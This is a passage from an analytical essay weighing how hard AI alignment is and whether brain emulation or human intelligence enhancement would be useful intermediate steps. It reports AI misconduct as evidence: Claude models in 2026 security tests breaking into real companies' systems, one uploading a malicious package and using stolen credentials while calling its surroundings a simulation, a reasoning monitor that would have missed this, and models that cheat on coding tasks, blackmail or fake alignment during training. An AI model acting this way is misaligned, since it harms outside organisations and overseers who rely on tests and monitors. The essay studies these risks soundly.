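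The weak point is that the AI has to refuse on every dangerous occasion that actually arises, including the first. Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful way to pursue them that its scruples don't quite rule out, and that his reply doesn't help with AI that fakes good behaviour during training. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems once they are smarter than people.

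*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replaces the single leap from Before to After with many small steps. People align an AI about as capable as they are. That AI aligns a slightly more capable successor, which does the same, so no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself. The effort put into oversight grows with the ability of the systems that need it.

This reply works only if the first AI is trustworthy and errors don't build up along the chain. If each of twenty steps had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that the whole chain preserved it would be 82%. At 95% per step, it would be only 36%. A commenter under the essay objects that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheats on one-hour programming tasks. Programmers can often check for such cheating automatically, but checking whether a piece of alignment research makes an AI safer or just helps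 it escape further oversight is much harder.

The replies make a stronger case that near-certainty of failure is unjustified than that alignment is easy. The essay claims only the first, and concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%.

### What people's estimates imply

Most published figures are for catastrophe, which also depends on how hard people try and on what a misaligned AI could do. The worked example gives a rough way to convert them. The direct route fails 5% of the time in the easy world and 95% of the time in the hard one, so if h is the chance that alignment is hard,

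chance of catastrophe = 0.05 × (1 − h) + 0.95 × h,

and therefore

h = (chance of catastrophe − 0.05) / 0.90.

The 30% threshold for the original stepping stone then corresponds to a 32% chance of catastrophe by the direct route, and the 74% threshold to about 72%.

Hubinger's figures need combining first. In early 2024 he gave separate chances that each of these would prove catastrophic:

- 5–10% for misalignment that appears just from training larger models to predict text.
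- 10–15% for later training that accidentally selects a misaligned "persona", or character, for the model to play.
- 20–25% for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, which rewards gathering resources and power.

By late 2025 he had lowered his figure for the first danger to 1–5%, because larger models had mostly remained predictors rather than becoming agents with their own goals. That danger was never the main one, so if the dangers are independent and his other two figures haven't changed, the total falls only from 32–43% to 29–39%.

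| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Implied chance that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Low end in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* | 10% | 6% |
| Hubinger's figures, combined as above | 29–39% | 26–38% |
| AI Futures Project, for development at full speed | 75% | 78% |
| High end in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* | 90% | 94% |

These are judgements by individuals and small groups, so they show how widely views differ, not what a typical expert thinks. They also concern slightly different events. Yudkowsky's figure, which the essay gives as more than 98%, doesn't fit the formula because the direct route still has a 5% chance of success in the hard world. Someone who holds his view has to put a lot of weight on the near-impossible world.

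Ben Garfinkel has a plausible explanation for the spread. People who study misaligned AI have loose analogies, abstract arguments, and observations of systems that may differ greatly from future ones, whereas people who study climate change have tested models and historical data. Evidence as weak as that for misaligned AI can't move anyone far from their starting estimate. Some people start near 50% and ask for evidence that things will go well, while others, including Garfinkel, start low and expect someone to persuade them to go higher. He also suggests that thinking more clearly about the risk would probably make people less worried. But the small chance that it would make them much more worried is a good reason to keep working on it.

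### What the 2026 incidents add

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

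In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic reran the episode from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

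The other two cases Anthropic has studied in depth were less alarming. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised the target was real, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise permitted this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Several of these findings could support optimism. The models never pursued anything beyond their assigned task and didn't try to hide what they had done. In a simulated replication, two newer models were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind the worst case.

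However, Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and its investigation found no single root cause. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it took the models' statements about a simulation at face value, but withdrew that description after closer study. If a developer with complete transcripts can misread a model whose actions people can still follow, checking a far more capable one will probably be very difficult.

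The improvement in the newer models is also hard to interpret. They took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in the replication. This doesn't show whether they would take harmful actions on the real internet. It is already a small-scale example of Yudkowsky and Soares's problem, because the safe test differs from the real situation in the respect that matters.

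The incidents are modest evidence that alignment is hard. They are much stronger evidence that current tests can miss serious faults, so people should be less confident in any reassuring test result.

### Why such evidence changes few minds

An observation should change someone's mind about whether alignment is hard only to the extent that it is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose steady improvement from one model to the next has a 90% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 70% chance if it is hard. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that alignment is hard should lower that to about 44% after seeing such improvement. Going from 50% to 30% would take evidence about 2.3 times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard, and going from 10% to 30% would take evidence nearly four times as likely if it is hard as if it is easy.

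Much of the evidence so far is probably weaker than that. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Leike reports that simple training measures nearly eliminated one family of bad behaviour, including blackmail, in Claude models from September 2025 onwards. That is real progress, but he calls it alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models do.

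Hubinger gives a more specific reason to expect the problem to change. Blackmail by today's models resembles the behaviour of AI villains in fiction. A more capable model may instead act out its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and if that character is misaligned, it could be much better at hiding its misalignment. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts a shift to a more brain-like kind of AI, to which reassuring evidence from language models may not apply. Even so, it considers the problem less intractable than Yudkowsky does.

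If today's systems are a poor guide to later ones, their failures are also weak evidence about later systems, and better training might remove them. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count each failure as evidence that it is hard without counting the many successes as evidence that it is easy. He is right that anyone who treats the failures as evidence has to treat the successes as evidence too.

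### Observations that would tell the worlds apart

The most informative observations would come from conditions that resemble the hard part of the problem, such as work that people can't easily check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current systems often aim to look successful, and that they barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that a program can't grade. Leike says that Anthropic's team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite spending much of the year on them. If training on checkable work began to produce honest effort on work that is hard to check, that would be good evidence that alignment is easier. Researchers could test for this with questions whose answers they know but withhold from the AI and its overseers.

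Researchers can also deliberately train a misaligned model, so that they know what is wrong with it, and then test whether their methods can find and fix the problem. This is called "model organisms" research, and Hubinger particularly wants to do it for long tasks that reward gaining power. Alignment would look easier if detection kept up as the models became more capable, and harder if detection fell behind, particularly detection by methods that examine the models' internal workings.

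Developers could also record predictions of how a model will behave before releasing it. Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour it saw in the incidents, but passing them would show only that Anthropic had learned from a known mistake. Tests that revealed the next serious problem before it occurred would be more informative.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that all of this still happens Before. They are right, and this makes failure stronger evidence than success. If methods fail on today's systems after years of effort, that is strong evidence that alignment is hard, and it can arrive in time to affect the decision. Evidence from success builds up only gradually, because each time the methods carry over to a new generation, it becomes somewhat less likely that the next will be different, but never impossible.

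### What range is defensible?

A reasonable person could now put the chance that today's researchers would fail at alignment anywhere from about 15% to 85%. These limits are a judgement rather than a calculation. An estimate well below 15% requires confidence that current methods will work on systems whose behaviour people can't check, even though tests have missed serious faults in systems people can check. An estimate well above 85% requires confidence that good behaviour won't carry over to more powerful AI, though so far it has carried over to new situations fairly well.

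Both thresholds from the worked example lie inside this range, so reasonable people can disagree about either stepping stone. But a wide range doesn't make every number in it equally good. The commenter who criticised the step-by-step plan gives the example of the last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone who can't do the multiplication might treat all ten digits as equally likely, until they notice that one of the numbers being multiplied is 10, so the answer must end in 0. There could be a similarly decisive argument about alignment that most people have missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think they have found it, but unlike the arithmetic, their argument has a disputed step.

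The thresholds also assume that a person's pessimism is entirely about the world where alignment is hard, with none of it about the world where alignment is nearly impossible. The case for either stepping stone weakens as more of that pessimism shifts to the near-impossible world.

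## Would copying human brains into computers be a good intermediate step?

Whole brain emulation could help people solve alignment by turning trusted researchers into software that others could copy, speed up and restart. Most doubts are about whether emulations could arrive before advanced AI, and how trying to build them would affect AI development.

### What an emulation has to reproduce

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary,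 it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

The distinction matters for safety because the main reason to trust an emulation is that it has the original person's motives. A good imitation of a kind person might not be kind in a situation the diary never covered.

Building an emulation requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is the state of a particular brain, including which neurons connect to which and how strongly. A map of these connections is called a connectome. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section under a microscope and trace every neuron from one section to the next.

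The other kind is the rules that neurons follow. Biologists have understood for decades how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They understand much less well how the junctions between neurons (synapses) strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over minutes to weeks. The microscopes that can resolve a synapse also destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change in an intact brain for a week. Without these rules, an emulation couldn't learn or form lasting memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That would be useless for alignment research, which takes years.

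### How far the field has come

*C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, shows how hard it is to work out the rules by which neurons operate. Researchers have had its complete wiring diagram for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the worm faithfully, though their models reproduce specific behaviours such as crawling. Researchers have also mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, and their models of it reproduce some activity already observed in its circuits. No one has recorded every electrical pulse from nearly all of any animal's neurons at once.

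Mapping has improved faster than recording. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the expense is labour to correct tracing errors, though AI may soon do most of this work. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the result another $7–21 billion.

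Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. These guesses assume that researchers first succeed with brains of under a million neurons. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. According to the memo, even these dates are for a generic brain that can't learn, rather than a copy of a particular person.

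### Why emulated researchers might be safer

Salamon and Shulman began their case for emulation with how much people already know about one another. An AI designed from scratch could have almost any goals, whereas an emulation would start with a human's. Salamon conceded that human motives have downsides, and illustrated the point with a picture of marching soldiers.

Because emulations would be fairly predictable, people could also design safety measures before the technology arrived. A project could test how an emulation behaves in a particular role, restore it from a saved copy and test it again. Salamon noted that moral objections might prevent such testing. A dictator could use the same method to keep an emulation loyal.

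The other argument for emulations is speed. In Salamon's example, which is based on the American lead in building the atomic bomb, fast emulations would turn a four-year lead into thousands of years of safety work. Emulations could also help with a problem that Yudkowsky describes jokingly: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, as better computers make dangerous experiments easier. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so the computers would not seem to them to be getting faster, and they could keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

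In the break-even model, these arguments mostly support a higher q, the chance of success once emulations exist. The arguments about human motives and advance preparation also support a higher s, the chance of getting through the stepping-stone stage safely.

Other features of emulations lower s. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Even if every member were a copy of a decent person, the group could be a new kind of power that no existing institution can restrain.

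### The second transition

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom doubts each part of the safety case. People understand ordinary brains better than they understand a new AI, but they would be less sure how an altered brain would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable. Copying someone's values may require a more exact emulation than copying their ability to do a job, so the first commercially useful emulations might be capable but not humane. Emulations might make the takeoff to superintelligence slower and easier to control, but a slower takeoff also makes it more likely that several rival powers emerge, which he considers bad.

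His most important objection is that people would still face a second transition, from emulations to AI. AI designed from scratch can eventually become more powerful than any emulation, because the architecture of a brain does not limit it. If that AI comes first, people face only one dangerous transition.

The second transition is a minor objection to emulations for a pessimist about alignment but a decisive one for an optimist. The stepping-stone route is better only if q is greater than p/s, where p is the chance of success by the direct route. Suppose the arrival of emulations carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so that s is 0.85. If the direct route has a 5% chance of success, emulations only need to raise the chance of success in the later transition to 6%. If the direct route has a 50% chance, they need to raise it to 59%. If the direct route has a 95% chance, they would need to raise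 it above 100%, which is impossible.

*Superintelligence 27* lists some reasons Bostrom gives for thinking emulations would improve the odds that the later transition to AI goes well. AI would be less of a shock to a world that already had many fast digital minds. The gap between the AI and whoever was trying to control it would be smaller, which probably makes control easier. And the group that led in emulation would have a longer lead, so it might be able to develop AI without rivals rushing it.

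Eth accepts that the second transition is much more dangerous than the first, and argues that this favours emulation. If most of the danger is in the move to AI designed from scratch, then who manages that move matters most. Eth also argues that a bad emulation would be easier to stop, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks the case for promoting emulation is better for someone who:

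- is pessimistic that humans will solve the problem of controlling AI;
- is less worried than he is about brain-like AI, a second transition and a world of several rival powers;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The condition about timing is presumably there because a push for emulation can change which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time.

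### Emulations that change themselves

The model's s also has to account for what emulations might do to their own minds. Nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it for higher intelligence, but an emulation could use trial and error. It could make many copies of itself, alter each one at random, keep those that did best on tests, and repeat the process. This could set off an intelligence explosion.

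The tests would select for intelligence and not for values, which is dangerous because each round could change what the emulation cares about. After many rounds, the result might be no more human than an AI built from scratch. But the altered minds might at some point be clever enough to work out how to improve themselves without further changes to their values. Whether this turns out well depends on whether they reach that point before they lose their human values.

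Going slowly would help, because each generation would have time to improve the method before using it again. The emulations could also stop once they were somewhat smarter than any human, and then use their intelligence to work on AI alignment. Both plans fail if anyone else with the technology is willing to go faster. It would therefore be safer for one careful organisation to control emulation, or for governments to regulate it heavily, than for everyone to have it. That protects against reckless users but increases the danger if the people in control are bad.

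The kind of person who volunteers also matters. Early scanning will destroy the brain and may well fail, which favours people who tolerate risk. Random changes to a brain usually damage it, so only someone who could accept creating many broken copies of themselves would experiment by making them. Neither trait tends to go with caution about values. Eth is more hopeful, because a public debate about whom to upload first would probably favour people of unusually good character. That seems plausible for a government programme but less so for a private or secret one.

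Even an emulation that doesn't modify its own mind may drift. Eth thinks small mistakes in an emulation would be tolerable because the brain is resilient. According to the memo, uploading someone might easily produce a mind that is effectively drunk or insane. They are probably right about different things. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the brain's moment-to-moment workings do seem robust. But antidepressants, lack of sleep and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme can all measurably affect how someone thinks, feels or remembers. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might seem normal in its first conversation but have a very different personality within a month. People would need to watch it for a long time before trusting it with anything important.

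### Brain-like AI

All of this assumes that a project aiming for emulation will achieve it. Technology coupling makes that doubtful, because the same research helps people build brain-like AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any person. Bostrom considers brain-like AI more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch, and Eth agrees. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align, and it would lack the compassion of a human brain. Eth draws safety as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe, and it becomes safer than AI designed from scratch only when it is close to a full copy.

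*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* disputes this ranking. It argues that developers who design an AI by working out the brain's essential computations could use what people know about human behaviour and neural mechanisms to predict what it would do. This is reassuring only if the AI also has something like human drives. Such knowledge would be a poor guide to an AI that had a human ability to learn but no human reason to care about anyone.

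If brain-like AI is the worst outcome, emulation is worth promoting only if doing so doesn't make brain-like AI more likely to come first. Eth says this explicitly and looks for research that would help emulation more than brain-like AI. Eth proposes nanoscale probes, tiny devices that would record what happens inside living synapses. Emulation needs that detail, while brain-like AI may need only general principles. The probes would also help brain-like AI overtake AI designed from scratch, but Eth thinks that race is less close than the one between emulation and brain-like AI, so the probes would be less likely to change its result.

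Other people have suggested that investing in brain scanning is safer than investing in models of neurons. Scans alone may not help an AI developer whose artificial neurons work differently from real ones. But developers can also train AI to imitate recorded brain activity directly. A programme that scans larger and larger pieces of brain for decades will produce a lot of data before it can emulate a person, and somebody will want to use that data to train AI.

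### Partial emulations

The argument that emulation research is harmful overall develops this worry. Here, a partial brain emulation is anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, along with the methods and knowledge for making it. A model that accurately predicts one neuron's behaviour over a long period would count. Because some of the brain's many components are much easier to measure and model than others, researchers will have many partial emulations long before they have a whole one.

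Brain emulation would become useful for AI development before it became safe. A partial emulation could make AI more capable as soon as it reproduced one of the brain's good methods of learning. But an emulated mind might need nearly all of its human features before it was safe to run, because people with fairly small brain abnormalities can behave harmfully. Until then, the project would mostly produce findings for AI developers to use. Flourish has reportedly raised about $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm", so at least one company already wants such findings.

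Supporters of emulation have suggested several ways around the problem, and the essay has an answer to each:

- A project could use machine learning to fill in whatever biologists can't measure. But the parts that it learned this way wouldn't be human. The result might match a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge.
- It could leave out how neurons change, which may be the brain's most dangerous secret. But then the emulation couldn't learn or think for long, and would be about as useful as existing language models.
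- It could copy the brain without trying to understand it. But no realistic scanner captures enough detail for that, and a tool that copies a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one.
- It could work in secret until it finished. But the project would be huge and take many years, and keeping it secret for that long is implausible.

In the model, these arguments raise d, the harm from an unfinished project, and lower f, the chance of finishing, but barely change s and q. The essay's author thinks a true emulation would carry large risks but probably be worth them.

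The reasoning is good, but little historical evidence supports it. The author, who does not claim expertise in neuroscience, acknowledges that few ideas seem to have passed from brain research to AI so far, and says this is because brain research hasn't got very far yet. That may be true, but it means the case depends on a prediction about later discoveries. The harm would also be smaller if Flourish or someone else found the dangerous methods first, because a later emulation project would then reveal much less that was new. The author accepts that racing to finish one might make sense in that situation.

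### Mapping the wiring

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, accepts much of this. Byrnes also expects that anyone trying to build an emulation would first understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody would then build it. But Byrnes defends connectomics, the part of the research that maps how neurons connect.

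The defence relies on a theory that the cortex and a few other brain regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other things, including producing innate drives such as the social instincts behind compassion. It would be much better to understand the drives first. If developers learned how to build a cortex before they knew how a brain comes to care about other people, they would have a powerful learner without knowing how to make it kind. Unfortunately, almost all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

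A wiring map would help far more with understanding the drives than with understanding how the cortex learns. Most connections in the cortex record what the animal has learned, so mapping them reveals how it learns only indirectly. The hypothalamus and brainstem are more like hundreds of special-purpose circuits, most of which nobody has bothered to trace. Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* makes a similar criticism that the most impressive maps so far cover small pieces of cortex and omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality.

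If Byrnes is right, connectomics can be worthwhile without leading to an emulation, because it would help people align brain-like AI directly, which raises p. In the model, d would then be negative, because even an unfinished project would leave the world better off. A complete human connectome would also raise f a little. If it were already available when researchers worked out the brain's rules, emulation might arrive almost as soon as brain-like AI. Byrnes still expects emulation to arrive later, perhaps by years, because a wiring map leaves out things like gene activity and the receptors on each neuron.

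The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The case against emulation research is about projects that aim to finish an emulation, and its author is unsure about connectomics alone. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether funders can tell safe research from dangerous research. People in AI safety have a bad record of accepting a little more AI progress in exchange for a lot more safety, and getting mainly the progress. That is a good reason to demand a specific argument. Byrnes gives one, identifying which circuits to map and explaining why the map would help alignment more than AI development. But Byrnes presents the underlying theory as personal opinion rather than consensus. If the cortex's wiring would reveal more than Byrnes thinks, the sign of d could change again.

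### When it could arrive and what it would cost

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a different reason for scepticism. It predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation will almost certainly come second. Human-level AI would then speed up the remaining work, but not the chemistry. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before they can be used in experiments, and deriving and checking the rules could take three to twelve months. Testing the whole process on a mouse would take another two to four months, and scanning a human brain two to four more. Most of these steps must happen in sequence. The memo puts the total at six months if nearly everything goes right, but more than a year is more realistic.

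The first emulations would be extremely expensive to run. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, powerful AI chips introduced in 2022, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At a middle figure of $40,000, an hour of the emulation's thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's work, depending on how fast the emulation ran. All the AI chips that the memo projects for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations if they were used for nothing else.

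More chips wouldn't achieve the thousandfold speed that Salamon imagined. A simulated brain advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to exchange results before the next step. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, and computing the neurons takes about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less than the computing alone takes.

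These hardware figures are rough, and Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the memo's appendices that contain the detailed calculations. The memo says that memory determines the number of chips and that an emulation needs 3 to 5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that would require 38,000 to 63,000 chips, so the lower estimates presumably assume some compression. An error of this size doesn't change the conclusion that emulations would be far more expensive than people.

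High costs lower q, because a few dozen researchers at five times human speed are much less help than a thousand years of extra work. But they also raise s, because nobody could fill the economy with cheap copies or quickly create a superorganism of millions if each emulation needed its own data centre. The cost wouldn't stop a government that thought survival was at stake. Running 20 emulations all year would cost about $7 billion, less than Schons's estimate for creating the first one. Cheaper chips would eventually make emulations both more useful and more dangerous.

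For a funder today, the returns also fall quickly, because the field is too small to absorb much money. The memo estimates that spending $10 million would lower existential risk by about 1.5 in a million, $100 million by three in a million, and $1 billion by about five in a million. Spending a hundred times as much would therefore reduce the risk by only about three times as much.

### What the estimates imply

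If AI arrives first, f is the chance of a moratorium on AI times the chance that the moratorium outlasts the work. The memo puts the chance of a moratorium at 10% if emulations are useful. Using the earlier figures for a year-long project, the chance that it outlasts the work is 37% if moratoriums last a year on average and 72% if they last three, so f is about 4% or 7%.

With f this low, the project is worthwhile only if failure does very little harm. The table shows how much an unfinished project could subtract from the direct route's chance of success before the project stopped being worthwhile. It uses the two worlds from the earlier example, in which the stepping stone carries a 15% risk.

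| Average length of a moratorium | Alignment equally likely to be easy or hard | Alignment certainly hard |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Three years | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |

Pessimism about alignment makes copying human brains into computers more attractive, as Bostrom thought, but even then the project is worthwhile only if it does little harm. A programme large enough to produce a human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and reveal a great deal about how brains learn, so it could easily do more harm than that.

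How much harm an emulation programme would do depends partly on how far current AI methods can go. If they lead to superintelligence within a few years, partial and whole emulations will both come too late to matter much, so d and f are both tiny. If current methods stall, as Byrnes expects, emulation has more time to arrive first, but methods taken from the brain would then be what AI developers were missing. So evidence that AI will take longer is not in itself an argument for an emulation programme, because a longer wait increases the potential harm as well as the chance of finishing.

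A moratorium would improve the odds more reliably, since it raises f without making discoveries about the brain more useful to developers who obey it. Developers who don't obey it are a problem, particularly if partial emulations let them build capable AI with fewer chips than inspectors look for. Even so, a large emulation programme makes much more sense under a well-enforced moratorium than now. Until then, the best investment in this area is probably mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem, which could help with alignment even if nobody completes an emulation.

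## Would raising human intelligence be a good intermediate step?

Raising human intelligence could produce more capable alignment researchers without copying anyone's brain into a computer. The work is mostly genetics and reproductive biology, so it would give AI developers far fewer ideas than brain emulation might. But the people born with higher intelligence would take decades to grow up, and some of them might choose to build dangerous AI.

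### Why alignment might need abler people

Dai suggested that people may be smart enough to build superintelligence but not smart enough to align it. There must be some level of ability below which people have almost no chance of building an aligned superintelligence. Present-day humans seem, at best, barely able to build an unaligned one. The two tasks probably don't take exactly the same ability, and building an aligned one is presumably harder.

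This is why Dai expected the risk of an accident to rise and then fall as the builders become more able. If today's researchers are still on the rising part of the curve, a small increase in ability would make an accident more likely, and only a large one would help. The curve also describes a single team, so a world with a few brilliant people would still have many others in the dangerous range.

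In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that greater ability might make people safer. They say today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution to alignment from one that only feels right, just as alchemists couldn't when they tried to turn lead into gold. People usually discover such mistakes when their ideas fail in practice, but with superintelligence they may not get a second attempt. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps more capable than him might still make plenty of mistakes, but would know how far to trust their own answers.

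A participant in an online discussion of brain emulation objected to the threshold argument. They said an absolute threshold is only the extreme case of a smoother claim, that extra intelligence helps alignment more than it helps AI development, and is no more plausible than milder cases. The reply was to imagine every combination of how able a species is and how hard alignment is. We can rule out the combinations where humans are far above the required level, because the problem would already look easy. Humans fall short in most of the rest, so it would be a lucky coincidence if they were just able enough.

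That answer assumes all the combinations are about equally likely, which is arbitrary. Someone could also have made the same argument against any great invention the day before it worked. The critic pointed out that people have built many astonishing things, which suggests that they are usually limited by time and attention. There could still be a threshold, but this argument doesn't make one likely.

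If today's researchers are capable of solving alignment but slow, a long enough pause in AI development could give them time to do it without enhancement, but a pause alone would only postpone failure if they are below the threshold of intelligence the problem requires.

### What the methods can do so far

Companies already sell embryo selection. Parents who use IVF have several embryos tested, and a company combines thousands of small genetic effects into a "polygenic score" for each one. City News Service's *Super babies?* (2026) reports that hundreds of children had been born after such screening by 2025, and that a full cycle costs $50,000 to $200,000.

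Nucleus Genomics, an American startup, makes the boldest claims about intelligence. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the top embryo instead of an average one would give a gain of half that, about 7 points. With five embryos, the gain would be about 5 points. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of only about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

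Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings and found that it accounted for about 19% of the variation in ability between them, after adjusting for the test's reliability. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026) objects that many polygenic scores partly reflect people's social circumstances and work poorly for people who aren't of European ancestry. Comparing siblings removes much of the first problem, since they usually grow up in the same home, but it doesn't help with the second, because these siblings all had European ancestry.

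Nobody has yet compared these predictions with the adult intelligence of people born from selected embryos. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The main American society for fertility doctors concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

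Even if Nucleus is right, a single round of embryo selection can't add much more to IQ. Its figures imply that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, compared with 15 for the whole population. Choosing the best of a thousand embryos would therefore add only about 15 points.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who also wrote the two *HIA and X-risk* essays, aims for many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion is at that level, so probably nobody alive is. Benson-Tilsen chose this target because navigating the creation of advanced AI probably means solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. Going further would add risk to the child for no clear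 reason.

The proposed method is to repeat the selection many times before creating an embryo. For example, researchers could make cultured cells shuffle their chromosomes, as cells do when they form eggs and sperm, then keep the cells with the best polygenic scores and shuffle again. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise the score by ten standard deviations in a few months for roughly $100,000. The score explains only about a ninth of the variation in intelligence, so its correlation with intelligence is about one third, and the expected gain in intelligence is 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

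Fifty points is still far short of the target for most families. A child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100 would reach 150. To reach 205, a child would have to start at 155, and about one person in 8,000 has an IQ that high. Better scores or more rounds of selection would reduce the gap, if the effects keep adding up.

*Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* (2026), a list of research that could speed up these methods, acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this by experiment. Nor has anyone shown that such large changes are safe. Other problems come before either of those:

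- A cell needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop into a healthy baby, and nobody knows how to restore them reliably after this kind of manipulation. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. Researchers have grown working eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not in humans.
- Cells pick up at least one new mutation each time they divide, and probably more. After several months in culture they might have hundreds, compared with a couple of dozen in a 20-year-old man's sperm.

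Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but they are further from working. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for editing genes in adult brains is 30 to 45 IQ points, because many relevant genes act only in childhood and the edits would miss many cells. Nobody has solved how to deliver the edits. Brain implants currently provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a large effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Existing electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

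### Would brighter people make AI safer?

Benson-Tilsen's simplest argument, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is a reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would lower the risk from AI. It would be odd if the present level were exactly the best, so more intelligence would probably lower the risk.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a good explanation of why the present level of human intelligence could be the safest in the short run without this being a coincidence. Laws, schools and social norms have adapted to people of roughly today's abilities, so a sudden change in either direction could make things worse. For example, regulators might be unable to understand what exceptionally able researchers were doing, or to notice when those researchers were lying.

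The main objection to enhancement is that many of the extra bright people would go into AI development, which offers money and status. They would also probably be more productive there than in alignment. AI developers can run experiments, combine one another's ideas, work in parallel and borrow from neighbouring fields. In alignment, the most important problems may not show up until the dangerous system exists, and a newcomer has to understand why many approaches fail before contributing a new one. Having many more fairly bright people would therefore help AI development more than alignment, which gains mainly from a few exceptional people.

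Speeding up AI development and alignment research equally wouldn't be enough. Suppose that dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both, dangerous AI would take 10 years and alignment would take 20. Dangerous AI would still come first, and it would arrive ten years sooner. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as AI development.

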